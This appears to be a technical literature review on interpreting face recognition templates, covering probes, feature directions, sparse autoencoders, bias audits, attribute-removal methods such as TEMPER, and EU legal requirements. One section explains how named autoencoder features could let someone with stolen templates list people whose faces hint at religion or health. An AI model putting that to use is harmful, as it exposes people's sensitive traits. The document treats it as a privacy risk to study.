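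Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, tried to describe templates in words. Their method, CLIP-SMU, leaves the face encoder unchanged and retrains CLIP's text encoder so that the vector for a caption points in the same direction as the template of the matching photograph. The training set had about 260,000 photographs with captions generated from 47 attribute labels. To describe a new template, the program lists the attributes, such as "male" or "young", whose text vectors have high cosine similarity to it.

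Manojlovska and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each attribute for comparison. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random face with the attribute scores higher than a random face without it. The table gives averages over the 20 attributes they report.

| Encoder | CLIP-SMU | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| SwinFace | 0.81 | 0.99 |

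The cosine between a template and a fixed text vector depends on a weighted sum of the template's coordinates, so the text encoder in effect supplies the weights of a linear probe for each attribute. The gap between the columns shows that these weights are worse than directly trained ones, not that the templates lack the information.

Manojlovska and colleagues conclude that AdaFace discards much attribute information. That is doubtful, because their AdaFace probe for gender has an AUC of only 0.75, whereas Terhörst and colleagues predicted gender almost perfectly from ArcFace, which has a similar loss. The probes may have trained for too short a time, or the images may not have been in the format that AdaFace requires. Noisy labels cannot explain the low AUC, since the same labels gave an AUC of 1.00 with SwinFace. SwinFace's high scores don't show what training on identity alone leaves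 in a template, because that network also learned to recognize attributes and expressions.

### Directions for noses, beards and head angles

A probe needs labels, and few datasets label details such as nose length. Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, avoided the need for labels by varying one part of the face while keeping the rest fixed. They took 163 frontal portraits and blended the nose from each into all the others. They then averaged the templates of all versions of each face and subtracted that average from each version's template, which left only the effect of the changing nose. PCA on these differences gave the main directions of variation. They repeated this for the eyes and the lower face.

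The study covers three convolutional encoders: a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary classification losses, and a smaller ResNet trained with ArcFace. To interpret a direction, Plesh and colleagues moved a template along it and turned the result into a picture with Deep Face Decoder, which SCOUT also uses. In all three encoders, the first three nose directions seemed to change the nose's length, bridge prominence and width. The eye directions changed shadows around the eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. The lower-face directions changed facial hair, cheekbones and the distance from nose to mouth.

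The evidence for these directions is visual, with no accuracy figures, and the published examples all use the same photograph. Plesh and colleagues find it concerning that the first direction for the lower face was facial hair, since people can shave. But PCA ranks directions by how much the templates vary along them, and beards may have differed more than jaws among the 163 portraits.

The team used labelled laboratory photographs to calculate difference-of-means directions for head angle, lighting and expression. The results were clearest for VGG-16, while the ArcFace network showed weaker changes in pose and expression. In all three encoders, the average templates for five head angles from −30 to 30 degrees formed a horseshoe when plotted in two dimensions.

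A single direction from linear regression changed the head angle properly in only one of the three encoders, possibly because a straight line can't follow a horseshoe-shaped curve. The published formula could also be the cause. To give a template the label $y$ when the regression predicts $\hat y$, the formula adds $(y-\hat y)\beta$ to the template, where $\beta$ holds the regression weights. This changes the prediction by $(y-\hat y)\|\beta\|^2$, which equals the required $y-\hat y$ only if $\beta$ has length one.

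### Geometry between people and within one person

Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, studied how templates are arranged at two scales, across different people and across photographs of the same person.

At the larger scale, they used about 55,000 CelebA photographs of 1,965 people and five encoders, including FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace. For each attribute, they compared distances between people who share it with distances between people who differ in it. If the attribute had no influence, the two distributions would be the same. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the largest gap between their cumulative curves, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Most attributes had a statistically significant gap, but the test assumes that the distances are independent,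 and they are not, because each template appears in many pairs. All the gaps were well below 1, so no attribute divides the templates into separate clusters.

Leroy and colleagues then asked which attributes have the largest gaps. They used entropy to measure how much each attribute varies among photographs of the same person. Entropy is zero if every photograph shows the same value and highest if half of them show the attribute. "Male" and "bald" have low entropy, while "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" have high entropy. The rank correlation between entropy and the KS statistic was between −0.57 and −0.66 in the five encoders. Attributes that stay the same for a person therefore tend to have the most influence on how people are arranged. However, the 40 attributes are not independent, since beards and make-up are both correlated with gender in CelebA.

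At the smaller scale, the team needed pictures of one person that differed in only one respect. They synthesized these with GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression, and used simple image processing to change brightness, hue and image quality. For each template, they found the direction $v$ in which it moves when an attribute changes slightly, and scaled that direction to length one. They then compared it with the direction $v'$ at nearby templates of the same person. The average is the invariance energy:

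$$\mathcal{E}=\operatorname{mean}\,(1-v\cdot v')$$

If lightening the hair moves one template in the direction (1, 0) and its neighbour in the direction (0.8, 0.6), the energy is 0.2. If the neighbour moved in the direction (0, 1) instead, the energy would be 1. Leroy and colleagues reason that an encoder learns to ignore an attribute by crumpling the space, so that neighbouring templates move in unrelated directions. High energy would then indicate that the encoder largely ignores the attribute.

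Contrast and lighting had the highest energy, and head angle and age had the lowest. FaceNet had lower energy than ArcFace and AdaFace for every attribute. As a check, the team fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace on synthetic people whose pictures varied in only one attribute, which teaches the encoder to ignore that attribute. Each attribute's energy rose most in the network fine-tuned on it.

The energy doesn't depend on how far a template moves, because all directions have length one. An attribute that shifted every template by a thousandth in the same direction would have zero energy. The energy is more useful for judging whether a single direction can represent the attribute across a person's photographs, as SCOUT's edits assume. Head angle can have low energy even though its templates lie on a horseshoe-shaped curve, because a short piece of the curve is nearly straight.

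### Why identity training leaves other information behind

Identity training labels photographs only with names, but some attributes help tell people apart. Sex and skull shape stay the same across a person's photographs and differ between people, so encoding them moves the centres of different people's templates apart and lowers the loss.

Smiles, shadows and head angles vary between photographs of the same person, so encoding them spreads out that person's templates. The loss discourages this spread only up to a point. Suppose a template lies 25 degrees from its own person's centre and 65 degrees from the nearest rival's. With ArcFace's usual settings, the score for the correct person is 64 cos(25° + 28.6°) ≈ 38, even after the 28.6° margin is added, and the rival's is 64 cos 65° ≈ 27. The loss is about 0.00002, so training has almost nothing left to correct, and the remaining 25 degrees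 leave plenty of room for traces of the smile or head angle.

Hair colour, beards, glasses and age fall in between. They can change, but they may be nearly constant across a dataset's photographs of one person. If most pictures of an actor date from the same few years, age helps to identify that actor almost as a permanent trait would. This could explain why Terhörst and colleagues found such attributes so easy to predict. Image quality probably remains in templates because blur destroys details that distinguish people, so the encoder cannot give a blurred photograph exactly the same template as a sharp one, even if that would lower the loss.

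Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, followed this process during training. In two convolutional encoders, they estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing the template reduces uncertainty about an attribute. Information about head angle, sex and age declined as training proceeded, fastest for head angle and slowest for age. The final-layer templates held the most information about age, then sex, then head angle. Head angle's low rank fits the explanation above, but age ranking above sex may not, since sex is the more stable trait. Those two are not quite comparable, however, because age has many possible values and can therefore carry more information.

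### Where the methods agree

The table compares the results for several properties. The probe figures are the balanced accuracies that Terhörst et al. measured with ArcFace on CelebA, except the head angle figure, which comes from the ResNet that Parde et al. studied. The SAE column covers the features that Rot et al. and Todorov et al. named.

| Property | Probe | Directions and geometry | SAE features |
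|---|---|---|---|
| Baldness | 94% | Stable for each person | Found in both studies |
| Beard | 91% | First lower-face direction | Found in both studies |
| Glasses | 91% | – | Found in both studies |
| Age | 84% ("young") | Low energy | Infants; older men with beards |
| Gender | 98% | Stable for each person | Only in combinations, such as bald white men |
| Smiling | 72% | Varies within a person | Found, but with low selectivity |
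| Nose shape | 76% ("big nose") | Length, bridge and width | None named |
| Head angle | Within about 7° | Low energy, curved path | None named |
| Blur, lighting | 68% (blur) | High energy (lighting) | None named |
| Bindi, caricatures | No labels | – | Found |

Every method that could test for baldness, beards and age finds them in templates. The results also consistently show that templates encode blur and lighting weakly, though 68% is still well above chance. The methods are only partly independent, because most use photographs of celebrities and similar lists of attributes. The encoders also differ from column to column.

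Most of the disagreements arise from differences in what each method could find. Probes cannot find a bindi without labels for it. Rot and colleagues named only features that are active for at most one photograph in a thousand, which excludes a feature for all men or for all faces turned to the left. Head angle also changes continuously along a curve, so an SAE might divide it among several features, each covering a range of angles, and an examiner looking at only one of them could easily miss the pattern. Plesh and colleagues found a direction for nose width only when they held the rest of the face constant.

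### What an SAE adds to a labelled probe

A feature in a JumpReLU SAE, or in a BatchTopK SAE after training, is active when a weighted sum of the template's coordinates exceeds a threshold. A feature used to detect baldness is therefore a linear probe whose weights were learned by reconstructing templates rather than from labels. So on any set of labelled faces, the best possible linear probe is at least as accurate as the best single feature.

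SCOUT's selectivity figures can be roughly compared with the accuracy of the probe trained by Terhörst and colleagues. A feature with selectivity $S$ has a balanced accuracy of $(1+S)/2$ on the positive and negative photographs. For ARC-iR100, selectivities of 0.57 for "bald" and 0.25 for "smiling" give about 79% and 62%. The probe scored 94% and 72%, with a different ArcFace network. SCOUT's figures also come from the photographs with the highest and lowest CLIP scores, which should be the easiest to classify. But the probe had hidden layers, which make it more flexible than a linear probe. SCOUT's features might also do better with a lower threshold, because SAE training makes each feature active for only a few faces.

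An SAE's main advantage is that it can find attributes nobody thought to label. One training run also provides thousands of candidate features, while each probe needs its own labelled examples. An SAE has two vectors for each feature, one for reading it and one for adding it to a template, and the two should often differ. Suppose the first number in a template is age plus some disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. The best way to read age is to subtract the second number from the first, with weights (1, −1), but a change in age moves the template along (1, 0). A linear probe supplies only the reading weights. Plesh and colleagues used such weights as an editing direction in their regression method, but their differences between average templates are better suited to editing.

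The drawback of an SAE is that it may leave an attribute out of its reconstruction or split it among several features, whereas a probe uses the whole template. A labelled probe also has a measured accuracy for a definition chosen in advance, so it is the better choice when the question is whether templates contain a particular attribute.

### Readable information and used information

An attribute can be easy to read from a template and still have little effect on matching. Let $x$ and $y$ be two templates of length one and $u$ a direction of length one. Their cosine similarity is the sum of two parts:

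$$x\cdot y=(x\cdot u)(y\cdot u)+x_\perp\cdot y_\perp$$

Here $x_\perp$ and $y_\perp$ are the templates with their components along $u$ removed. Suppose every man has a component of 0.05 along $u$ and every woman −0.05. A probe could then identify gender perfectly, but this direction would add only 0.0025 to the similarity between two men and subtract the same amount for a man and a woman. A probe's success depends on the size of the difference between the groups relative to the scatter within them, whereas the effect on the similarity score depends on the absolute size of the components.

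A more realistic case is the network that Parde and colleagues studied, where gender explained 0.45% of an average unit's variance. If the templates have length one, are centred on zero and have equal variance in every unit, gender raises the similarity of a same-gender pair by about 0.0045 and lowers that of a mixed pair by the same amount. This is tiny compared with a match threshold of 0.2 or 0.3, but it can still matter for rare errors. If different-person scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.06 and the threshold gives an FMR of about 1 in 10,000, this shift alone makes false matches 1.8 times as common in same-gender pairs as in mixed ones.

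Testing whether a match depends on an attribute requires changing or removing that attribute. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) transformed ArcFace templates until the best of four kinds of classifier could predict gender with at most 52.5% balanced accuracy. The system still accepted 82.4% of same-person pairs on IJB-C, so most matches do not need readable gender information.

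Error rates provide indirect evidence. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2021) compared the errors of FaceNet and ArcFace on photographs with and without each of 47 attributes, using control groups to check whether unbalanced test data could explain the differences. Accessories, hairstyles, hair colours and face shapes all affected performance. These effects do not establish that the encoder uses a direction for each attribute, because a hat, for example, could cause errors either because the template records it or because it hides the forehead.

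## Uses in biometric research: bias audits, privacy and explaining a match

Researchers usually check a face recognition system for bias by labelling photographs with attributes such as race and gender and comparing the groups' error rates. This can miss a group with high error rates if nobody labelled it. Directions in template space might help find such groups, remove sensitive information from templates, or explain why two photographs matched. Neither FaceMINT nor SCOUT tests its SAEs on these tasks, so most of the evidence comes from other methods.

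### Finding groups with many false matches

Serna (2025), in *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings*, revised in March 2026, introduced LatentAlign, which finds groups of faces without attribute labels. It only needs to know which photographs show the same person. The program scales all templates to length one and builds a group in four steps:

1. It links photographs whose templates have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 and takes a closely linked cluster as the seed group.
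2. It averages the templates in the group and scales the result to length one, which gives the group's direction. Each photograph's weight is one divided by the number of photographs of that person in the group.
3. It finds the photograph outside the group whose template has the highest cosine with this direction, adds it to the group and recalculates the direction.
4. It repeats the third step until no remaining photograph has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with the direction.

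The weights stop one person from dominating the average. Suppose the seed group contains three photographs of Anna and one of Beth. A plain average would be three quarters Anna, and the group would fill up with people who look like her. With the weights, each photograph of Anna counts a third as much as the one of Beth, so both women contribute equally. As more people join the group, their individual features average out and their shared features remain.

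The choice of seed still affects who ends up in the group. When Serna started from a single photograph, the group filled with lookalikes, and a seed of four Asian women in tennis caps produced a group of other people in tennis caps. However, randomly chosen seeds produced groups with similar false match rates, so the method doesn't depend on the linking step.

Serna tested four encoders on CelebA and on RFW, a dataset of about 40,000 photographs designed to measure racial bias. Five vision-language models labelled the RFW photographs with ten attributes, such as age, ancestry and headwear. Serna used these labels to define the closest group to each of four LatentAlign groups. The table shows the FMRs for ArcFace at a threshold that gives an FMR of 0.1% on the whole dataset, and the ratio between the FMRs of the two groups in each pair for all four encoders.

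| Group | Labelled group | LatentAlign group | Ratio, four encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blonde women | 1.5% | 5.2% | 2.7–3.4 |
| Young Indian women | 5.2% | 18.0% | 3.2–4.4 |
| Older Indian men with turbans | 15.2% | 21.5% | 1.2–1.5 |
| Chinese men with moustaches, black-and-white photographs | 14.5% | 31.8% | 2.2–2.6 |

The ratios are more informative than the rates themselves, because ArcFace's FMR on a random group was 0.57% when it should have been close to 0.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the last row, some of the extra false matches may come from the style of the pictures. No label covered black-and-white photographs, so the labelled group includes colour ones. Serna acknowledges that the method can't separate attributes from lighting, pose or resolution. The groups also contain too few same-person pairs for a reliable FNMR.

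### How much of the excess comes from the selection

The high FMRs come partly from how LatentAlign selects photographs. If two templates each have a cosine of $\tau$ with the group's direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about $\tau^2$. On CelebA, a $\tau$ of 0.40 gives ArcFace groups of about 100 photographs. Strangers in such a group would have an average similarity of about 0.16 instead of zero. If different-person scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, as in the earlier examples, the threshold for an FMR of 0.1% is about 0.185, and roughly 30% of the strangers in the group would match, whatever their faces had in common.

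The encoder does confuse these photographs, so the false matches are real. But the comparison with labelled groups is unfair, because LatentAlign selects photographs whose templates are similar and then measures how similar they are. A fairer test would be to describe the group in words, collect new photographs that fit the description and measure the FMR on those.

The comparison with other clustering methods is fairer, because they also select by template. At equal group sizes, LatentAlign found groups with higher FMRs than k-means, DBSCAN and nearest-neighbour search. Its groups also shared more visible traits, which selecting by template does not guarantee. With ArcFace on RFW, two photographs in a LatentAlign group differed on an average of 1.86 of the ten labels, compared with 2.13 for DBSCAN and 2.65 for spherical k-means, which groups templates by cosine similarity.

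### What an audit with sparse features would have to show

The people whose photographs activate a given sparse feature form a candidate group. Some of FaceMINT's features, such as "young male Asians", resemble the groups that LatentAlign found. But neither Rot and colleagues nor Todorov and colleagues report false match rates for the people who share a feature.

To match LatentAlign, an SAE would have to find groups of the same size with FMRs at least as high, at the same global threshold and for several encoders. The groups would also need enough people, because FMR is measured on pairs of different people. One hundred people form 4,950 such pairs, but the 41 people in the top photographs for FaceMINT's bindi feature form only 820.

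The objection to LatentAlign also applies to a sparse feature, because it too selects people by their templates. A high FMR among new people chosen by the feature's description would again be stronger evidence. If removing the feature's direction from all templates then lowered the group's FMR at a new threshold without raising the FNMR, the removal would also be a possible remedy.

### Removing gender or ethnicity from templates

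Someone who steals a database of templates can predict the gender and ethnicity of the people in it. Öztürk and colleagues designed TEMPER to remove one such attribute without retraining the encoder. It shortens each template from 512 numbers to a smaller number, such as 22 or 42, with a linear map. The map starts as PCA. Training then alternates between teaching a classifier to predict the attribute from the shortened templates and adjusting the map to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. Giving everyone the same template could achieve this, so another loss term keeps the similarity of same-person pairs close to its original value.

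Templates can still reveal an attribute even when the classifier used in training does little better than guessing. In one variant of TEMPER, the training classifier predicted gender with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy, but a new classifier trained on the finished templates reached at least 62.2%. The team therefore trained four new kinds of classifier for every method and reported the highest accuracy, which they call the leakage. Guessing gives 50% for gender and 25% for the four ethnic groups. The table shows the lowest FNMR each method achieved on IJB-C at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 with leakage close to guessing.

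| Method | FNMR, gender leakage at most 52.5% | FNMR, ethnicity leakage at most 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 17.6% | 20.4% |
| Best earlier method | 23.3% | 79.2% |
| PCA only | 94.9% | 62.7% |

The original templates have an FNMR of 2.4%, with leakage of 96.0% for gender and 90.0% for ethnicity. TEMPER is clearly the best of these methods, but it makes recognition much worse. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the FNMR rises from 3.7% to 29.0% when TEMPER hides gender and 33.0% when it hides ethnicity, while the NIST guidelines recommend less than 5%. Allowing gender leakage of up to 55% makes the loss smaller, with an FNMR of 7.9% at an FMR of 1 in 1,000.

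Most of the reduction in gender leakage comes from shortening the template. Using PCA to cut it to 22 numbers lowers leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, and TEMPER's training lowers it further, to 52.2%.

The ethnicity results are less secure. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on half of the test people and used them on the other half, every ethnicity setting leaked more than 27.5%. In one setting, leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. For gender, the setting with 22 numbers stayed close to chance.

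No method can hide gender and ethnicity labels completely if the template still identifies people perfectly, because knowing who someone is also determines their labels. An attacker who already has a labelled photograph of a person can match it to the stolen template and read the person's gender or ethnicity from the label. TEMPER can therefore protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled photograph.

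The result most relevant to SAEs is for LEACE, a comparison method that changes templates so that no linear classifier can predict the attribute. LEACE reduced the linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural network still reached 96.0%, about the same as before. This can happen if, for example, men's templates lie at both ends of some direction and women's in the middle, because no single cut-off separates them. Deleting a sparse feature removes only one direction, so it is unlikely to hide gender from a determined attacker.

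Removing gender also made false matches more equal between women and men. In a TEMPER setting with 57.0% leakage, the false match rate for women fell from 1.8 to 1.1 times the rate for men. However, wrong rejections became more common for both groups and remained more common for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

### Unlearning attributes during training

Removing information doesn't always make recognition worse. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, trained a Swin transformer to recognize people while learning some attributes and unlearning others. To unlearn hats, for example, they trained a small classifier to predict from the template whether a person is wearing a hat, and changed the encoder's weights in the direction that made this prediction worse. The table shows the average accuracy over five verification tests, most of which involve large age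 differences.

| Attributes used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.13% |
| Learn eye area, mouth and nose | 84.66% |
| Learn these, unlearn accessories | 84.74% |
| Learn these, unlearn hair | 84.04% |
| Learn all five groups | 84.26% |

Unlearning accessories (hats and earrings) improved accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points, or about five of the 6,000 test pairs. The paper gives one result per configuration, so the improvement could be due to chance, but unlearning accessories did no visible harm.

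Unlearning hair lowered accuracy by 0.62 points. Dias and colleagues suspect that the encoder uses hair as a shortcut, because people in such datasets tend to have the same hair in most of their photographs. To test this, they trained a classifier to decide from the attribute labels alone whether two photographs show the same person. With hair labels, it reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

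That figure is less impressive next to the 75.1% for accessories, which have only two labels. Even if nobody changed their hat or earrings between photographs, 75% would be possible only if half of all pairs of strangers differed in one of them. This seems unlikely, so the way the pairs were put together may have made the task easier. The hair explanation is plausible, but testing it properly would require photographs of the same people with different hair.

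### Named features can expose sensitive traits

A dictionary of named features can also help an attacker. FaceMINT includes trained SAEs for public encoders, with named features such as "Arab headdress", "bindi", "overweight" and "infants". Anyone with stolen templates from the same encoder could run them through the SAE and list the people whose templates activate a given feature, without collecting labelled photographs. Some of these features hint at religion or health, which few attribute datasets label.

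The extra risk is small for gender and ethnicity, because an ordinary classifier already predicts them well. FaceMINT's features also probably miss many of the people who fit them, so an attacker would get an incomplete list, though it could still harm the people on it.

The same dictionary could help test privacy methods. Öztürk and colleagues measured leakage of two attributes chosen in advance. Training an SAE on the transformed templates could reveal other sensitive traits left in them.

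### Splitting a match score into features

A heat map can show which regions of two photographs mattered for a match. An SAE could in principle name the shared properties and say how much each one added to the score. Let $f_i$ and $g_i$ be the strengths of feature $i$ in the codes of two templates $x$ and $y$, and let $b$ be the decoder's starting point. The reconstructions are

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i d_i,\qquad \hat y=b+\sum_j g_j d_j$$

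Multiplying them out gives

$$\hat x\cdot\hat y=b\cdot b+\sum_i(f_i+g_i)\,b\cdot d_i+\sum_i\sum_j f_i g_j\,d_i\cdot d_j$$

The first term is the same for every pair of faces. The second depends on how each face's features align with the starting point, and the third sums contributions from every pair of features. When $i=j$, the feature is the same in both faces and contributes $f_i g_i$ if its dictionary vector has length one. The other contributions come from pairs of different features whose vectors are not perpendicular.

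Suppose an SAE has three features (glasses, beard and cap), $b$ is zero and all dictionary vectors have length one. The cosine between the vectors is 0.2 for glasses and beard, 0.1 for glasses and cap, and −0.3 for beard and cap. The first face has the code (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the second has (0.5, 0.3, 0.4). The rows show the first face's features and the columns show the second's.

| | Glasses, 0.5 | Beard, 0.3 | Cap, 0.4 |
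|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.036 | 0.024 |
| Beard, 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.120 | −0.048 |
| Cap, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shared glasses contribute 0.300 of the 0.472 total, shared beards contribute 0.120, and pairs of different features contribute the other 0.052. These cross terms can't all be zero in a real SAE because, as *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* points out, a dictionary with more vectors than dimensions cannot have all of them perpendicular.

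The encoder compares the original templates, however, not their reconstructions. If $e$ and $h$ are the parts that the SAE fails to reproduce, then $x=\hat x+e$ and $y=\hat y+h$, so

$$x\cdot y=\hat x\cdot\hat y+\hat x\cdot h+e\cdot\hat y+e\cdot h$$

Only the first term splits into features. If the original templates in the example have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.60, 0.128 of that score remains unexplained. Scaling the reconstructions to length one does not solve this, because it would raise their similarity to 0.83, well above the encoder's score.

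### How complete and readable the split would be

The gap could be large for the SAEs in SCOUT. For ADA-iR50, the missing part accounts for about 40% of the template's squared length, so the term $e\cdot h$ alone could lie anywhere between −0.40 and 0.40. AdaFace's match threshold is only about 0.25. The missing parts may also matter most for telling people apart, because strangers can share features like glasses and a beard, and the SAE leaves out finer details that two photographs of one person probably share.

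FaceMINT's TopK SAE for AdaFace captures almost all of the template, but it uses 400 active features per face, so the match score would split into as many as 160,000 contributions. If all features were equally strong and the template had length one, a shared feature would contribute only about 0.0025. With SCOUT's 32 active features, there are at most 1,024 contributions, and a shared feature would contribute about 0.02.

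The split could also change if researchers trained the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs for language models learn partly different features from different random seeds, although training for longer made the features more similar. Researchers using two SAEs could therefore explain the same match with different features. An explanation would be more convincing if the largest contributions were the same across several SAEs.

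Even a stable split would not predict what would happen if someone took off their glasses. In FaceMINT's editing tests, changes like this moved the template much further than one feature could account for.

### Evidence from text and medical images

No face recognition study appears to have split match scores in this way. The closest evidence comes from text search. In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on vectors from SimLM, a model that ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector. They measured search quality by the position of the correct passage, with a full point for first place, half a point for second and so on down to tenth. Reconstructions with 32 active features kept 80% of the original quality, and those with 128 kept 90%. But the features were harder to interpret with 128 active, as a language model's accuracy at spotting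 the one passage that did not activate a feature fell from 86% to 76%.

Park and colleagues also built a search method that sums contributions only from features that the query and the passage share, weighting rare features more heavily. It scored 0.368, compared with 0.411 for the original vectors. Shared features alone can therefore rank texts usefully.

Annotators saw a query, two passages and descriptions of their active features, then predicted which passage the model would rank higher. They were right in 90% to 94% of cases. This does not establish that the descriptions helped, because the annotators could also read the passages and choose the more relevant one. The paper reports no comparison with people who saw only the query and passages.

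Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, searched for similar CT and MRI images using only each image's five strongest features. With the medical model BiomedParse, the retrieved images had an average cosine similarity of 0.954 to the reference image, compared with 0.976 when the search used the full vectors. With the general image model DINOv3, the figures were 0.831 and 0.895. A single feature gave 0.93 with BiomedParse, so many of its images probably have similar vectors anyway. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen images for comparison.

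Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on vectors from a BiomedParse network with random weights, a control that the face studies lack. Some of these SAEs reproduced more than 90% of the variation in the vectors, yet their sparse features were poor at predicting which organs an image showed. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

Text and medical search are easier to explain with broad categories than face matching is. A useful search result can share a topic or a body part with the query, but a face recognition system must reject a stranger with the same age, hair and glasses. Success in either kind of search is therefore only weak evidence that a short list of shared features could explain a face match.

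### What the law requires

Rot and colleagues give a legal reason for their work, writing that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explicitly requires any automated decision affecting individuals to be interpretable, but the regulation is narrower. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For such decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require organizations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in recital 71, which is not binding. In February 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 15 as requiring an understandable account of how an organization used a person's data to reach the decision. None of these articles requires the model itself to be interpretable, and a border gate that sends rejected travellers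 to an officer may not fall under Article 22.

The EU AI Act is closer to FaceMINT's description. It treats remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, as high-risk. This category excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be, as a passport gate does. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, and must allow for human oversight. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a remote identification before anyone acts on it. The Act does not prescribe SAEs or any other method of interpretation.

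The Act also limits what people may do with named features. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's traits, such as race, religion or sexual orientation. It makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets.

Under the version of the Act adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for biometric and several other uses. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the binding date.

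## Do findings transfer between model families?

A border agency or research group will often use a different encoder from the ones in FaceMINT and SCOUT, so it matters which findings also hold for that encoder. "Transfer" can mean three things. A method transfers if researchers can apply it to another encoder and again find features they can name. A concept transfers if both encoders have a feature for it, such as one for baseball caps. A feature transfers if it has a counterpart in the other encoder that responds to the same photographs.

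A concept can transfer between encoders even if the features that represent it respond to different photographs. For example, if one encoder's feature responds to white caps and another's to dark caps, an examiner might label both "baseball caps", although no photograph activates both.

### What FaceMINT and SCOUT tested

The method transfers. FaceMINT found nameable features in a convolutional network and a transformer, and SCOUT applied one set of SAE settings to two convolutional networks and two transformers.

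The evidence that concepts transfer between networks is mixed. Rot and colleagues write that AdaFace and SwinFace share many concepts, and see this as a sign that networks with a similar training goal converge. But they present eight features from each encoder, and no feature name appears in both lists. They also write that the two networks have different training sets, whereas Todorov and colleagues list MS1MV2 as the training set of both. If Todorov and colleagues are right, some shared concepts could come from the same training photographs.

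SCOUT provides better evidence, because its search found a "bald" feature in all four encoders. Its comparison with image editors also used all four encoders for smiling, eyeglasses and East Asian faces, so the search must have found features for those concepts too. These attributes are all common, but Todorov and colleagues show the more unusual features, such as "singing" and "forehead dot", in one encoder each and do not report whether the search found them in the others.

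Neither study tests whether individual features transfer. For "bald", the published figures give only a lower limit on the overlap between two encoders' features. The 1,024 positive photographs were selected using CLIP, without the face encoders, so the set should be the same for every encoder. Judging by the selectivity scores, the ADA-iR50 feature is active for at least 72% of these photographs and the ARC-iR100 feature for at least 57%. Both features must therefore be active for at least 29% of the set (72 + 57 − 100), but the true overlap could be much larger. Todorov and colleagues could count it from the activations they already computed.

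### Are convolutional networks easier to read?

Rot and colleagues found AdaFace much easier to interpret than SwinFace. They suggest that convolutional networks have built-in image structure that transformers must learn, but they leave open whether the difference comes from the networks or from their own library.

Their SAE results only partly support this view. The AdaFace SAEs kept more of their features alive, but the SwinFace SAEs needed fewer active features in all four designs. In SCOUT, which used the same settings throughout, the SAEs reconstructed templates from the two transformers slightly better than templates from the two convolutional networks. The ADA-ViT transformer had the most selective "bald" feature.

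The clearest difference is that image synthesis failed far more often for SwinFace than for AdaFace. The tools could explain part of this, since DIP generates images with a convolutional network, which may suit a convolutional encoder better. The scale of the activations also differed. In the editing tests, SwinFace templates had an average length of about 1.4, compared with about 20 for AdaFace. SwinFace's eyeglasses feature had an average activation of 0.17, while the AdaFace features ranged from 0.47 to 1.73. If the team used the same step size and penalties for both encoders, these settings may have suited AdaFace better.

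The two networks differ in training as well as architecture. They have different recognition losses, and SwinFace also learned to estimate age, expression and other attributes, which requires additional labelled data. Comparing SCOUT's four encoders does not isolate the cause either, because their training also varies. ADA-iR50 and ADA-ViT share a loss but were trained on different datasets, and SWIN-T was trained on the same dataset as ADA-iR50 with a different loss.

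A proper comparison needs two encoders that differ only in architecture. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) used such a pair, a 101-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, both trained with the AdaFace loss on WebFace4M. They fitted a linear map from each encoder's templates to CLIP's image vectors. They then mapped templates of celebrities who were absent from the fitting data and compared each result with CLIP's text vectors for 500 names. The nearest name was correct for 24.7% of photographs with the ResNet and 63.0% with the transformer, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

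In this test, the transformer's templates were easier to read. But CLIP's image network is also a transformer, and two transformers may be easier to map onto each other, which would bias the test. The test also measures how well a linear map exposes identity, whereas Rot and colleagues looked for features that people can name.

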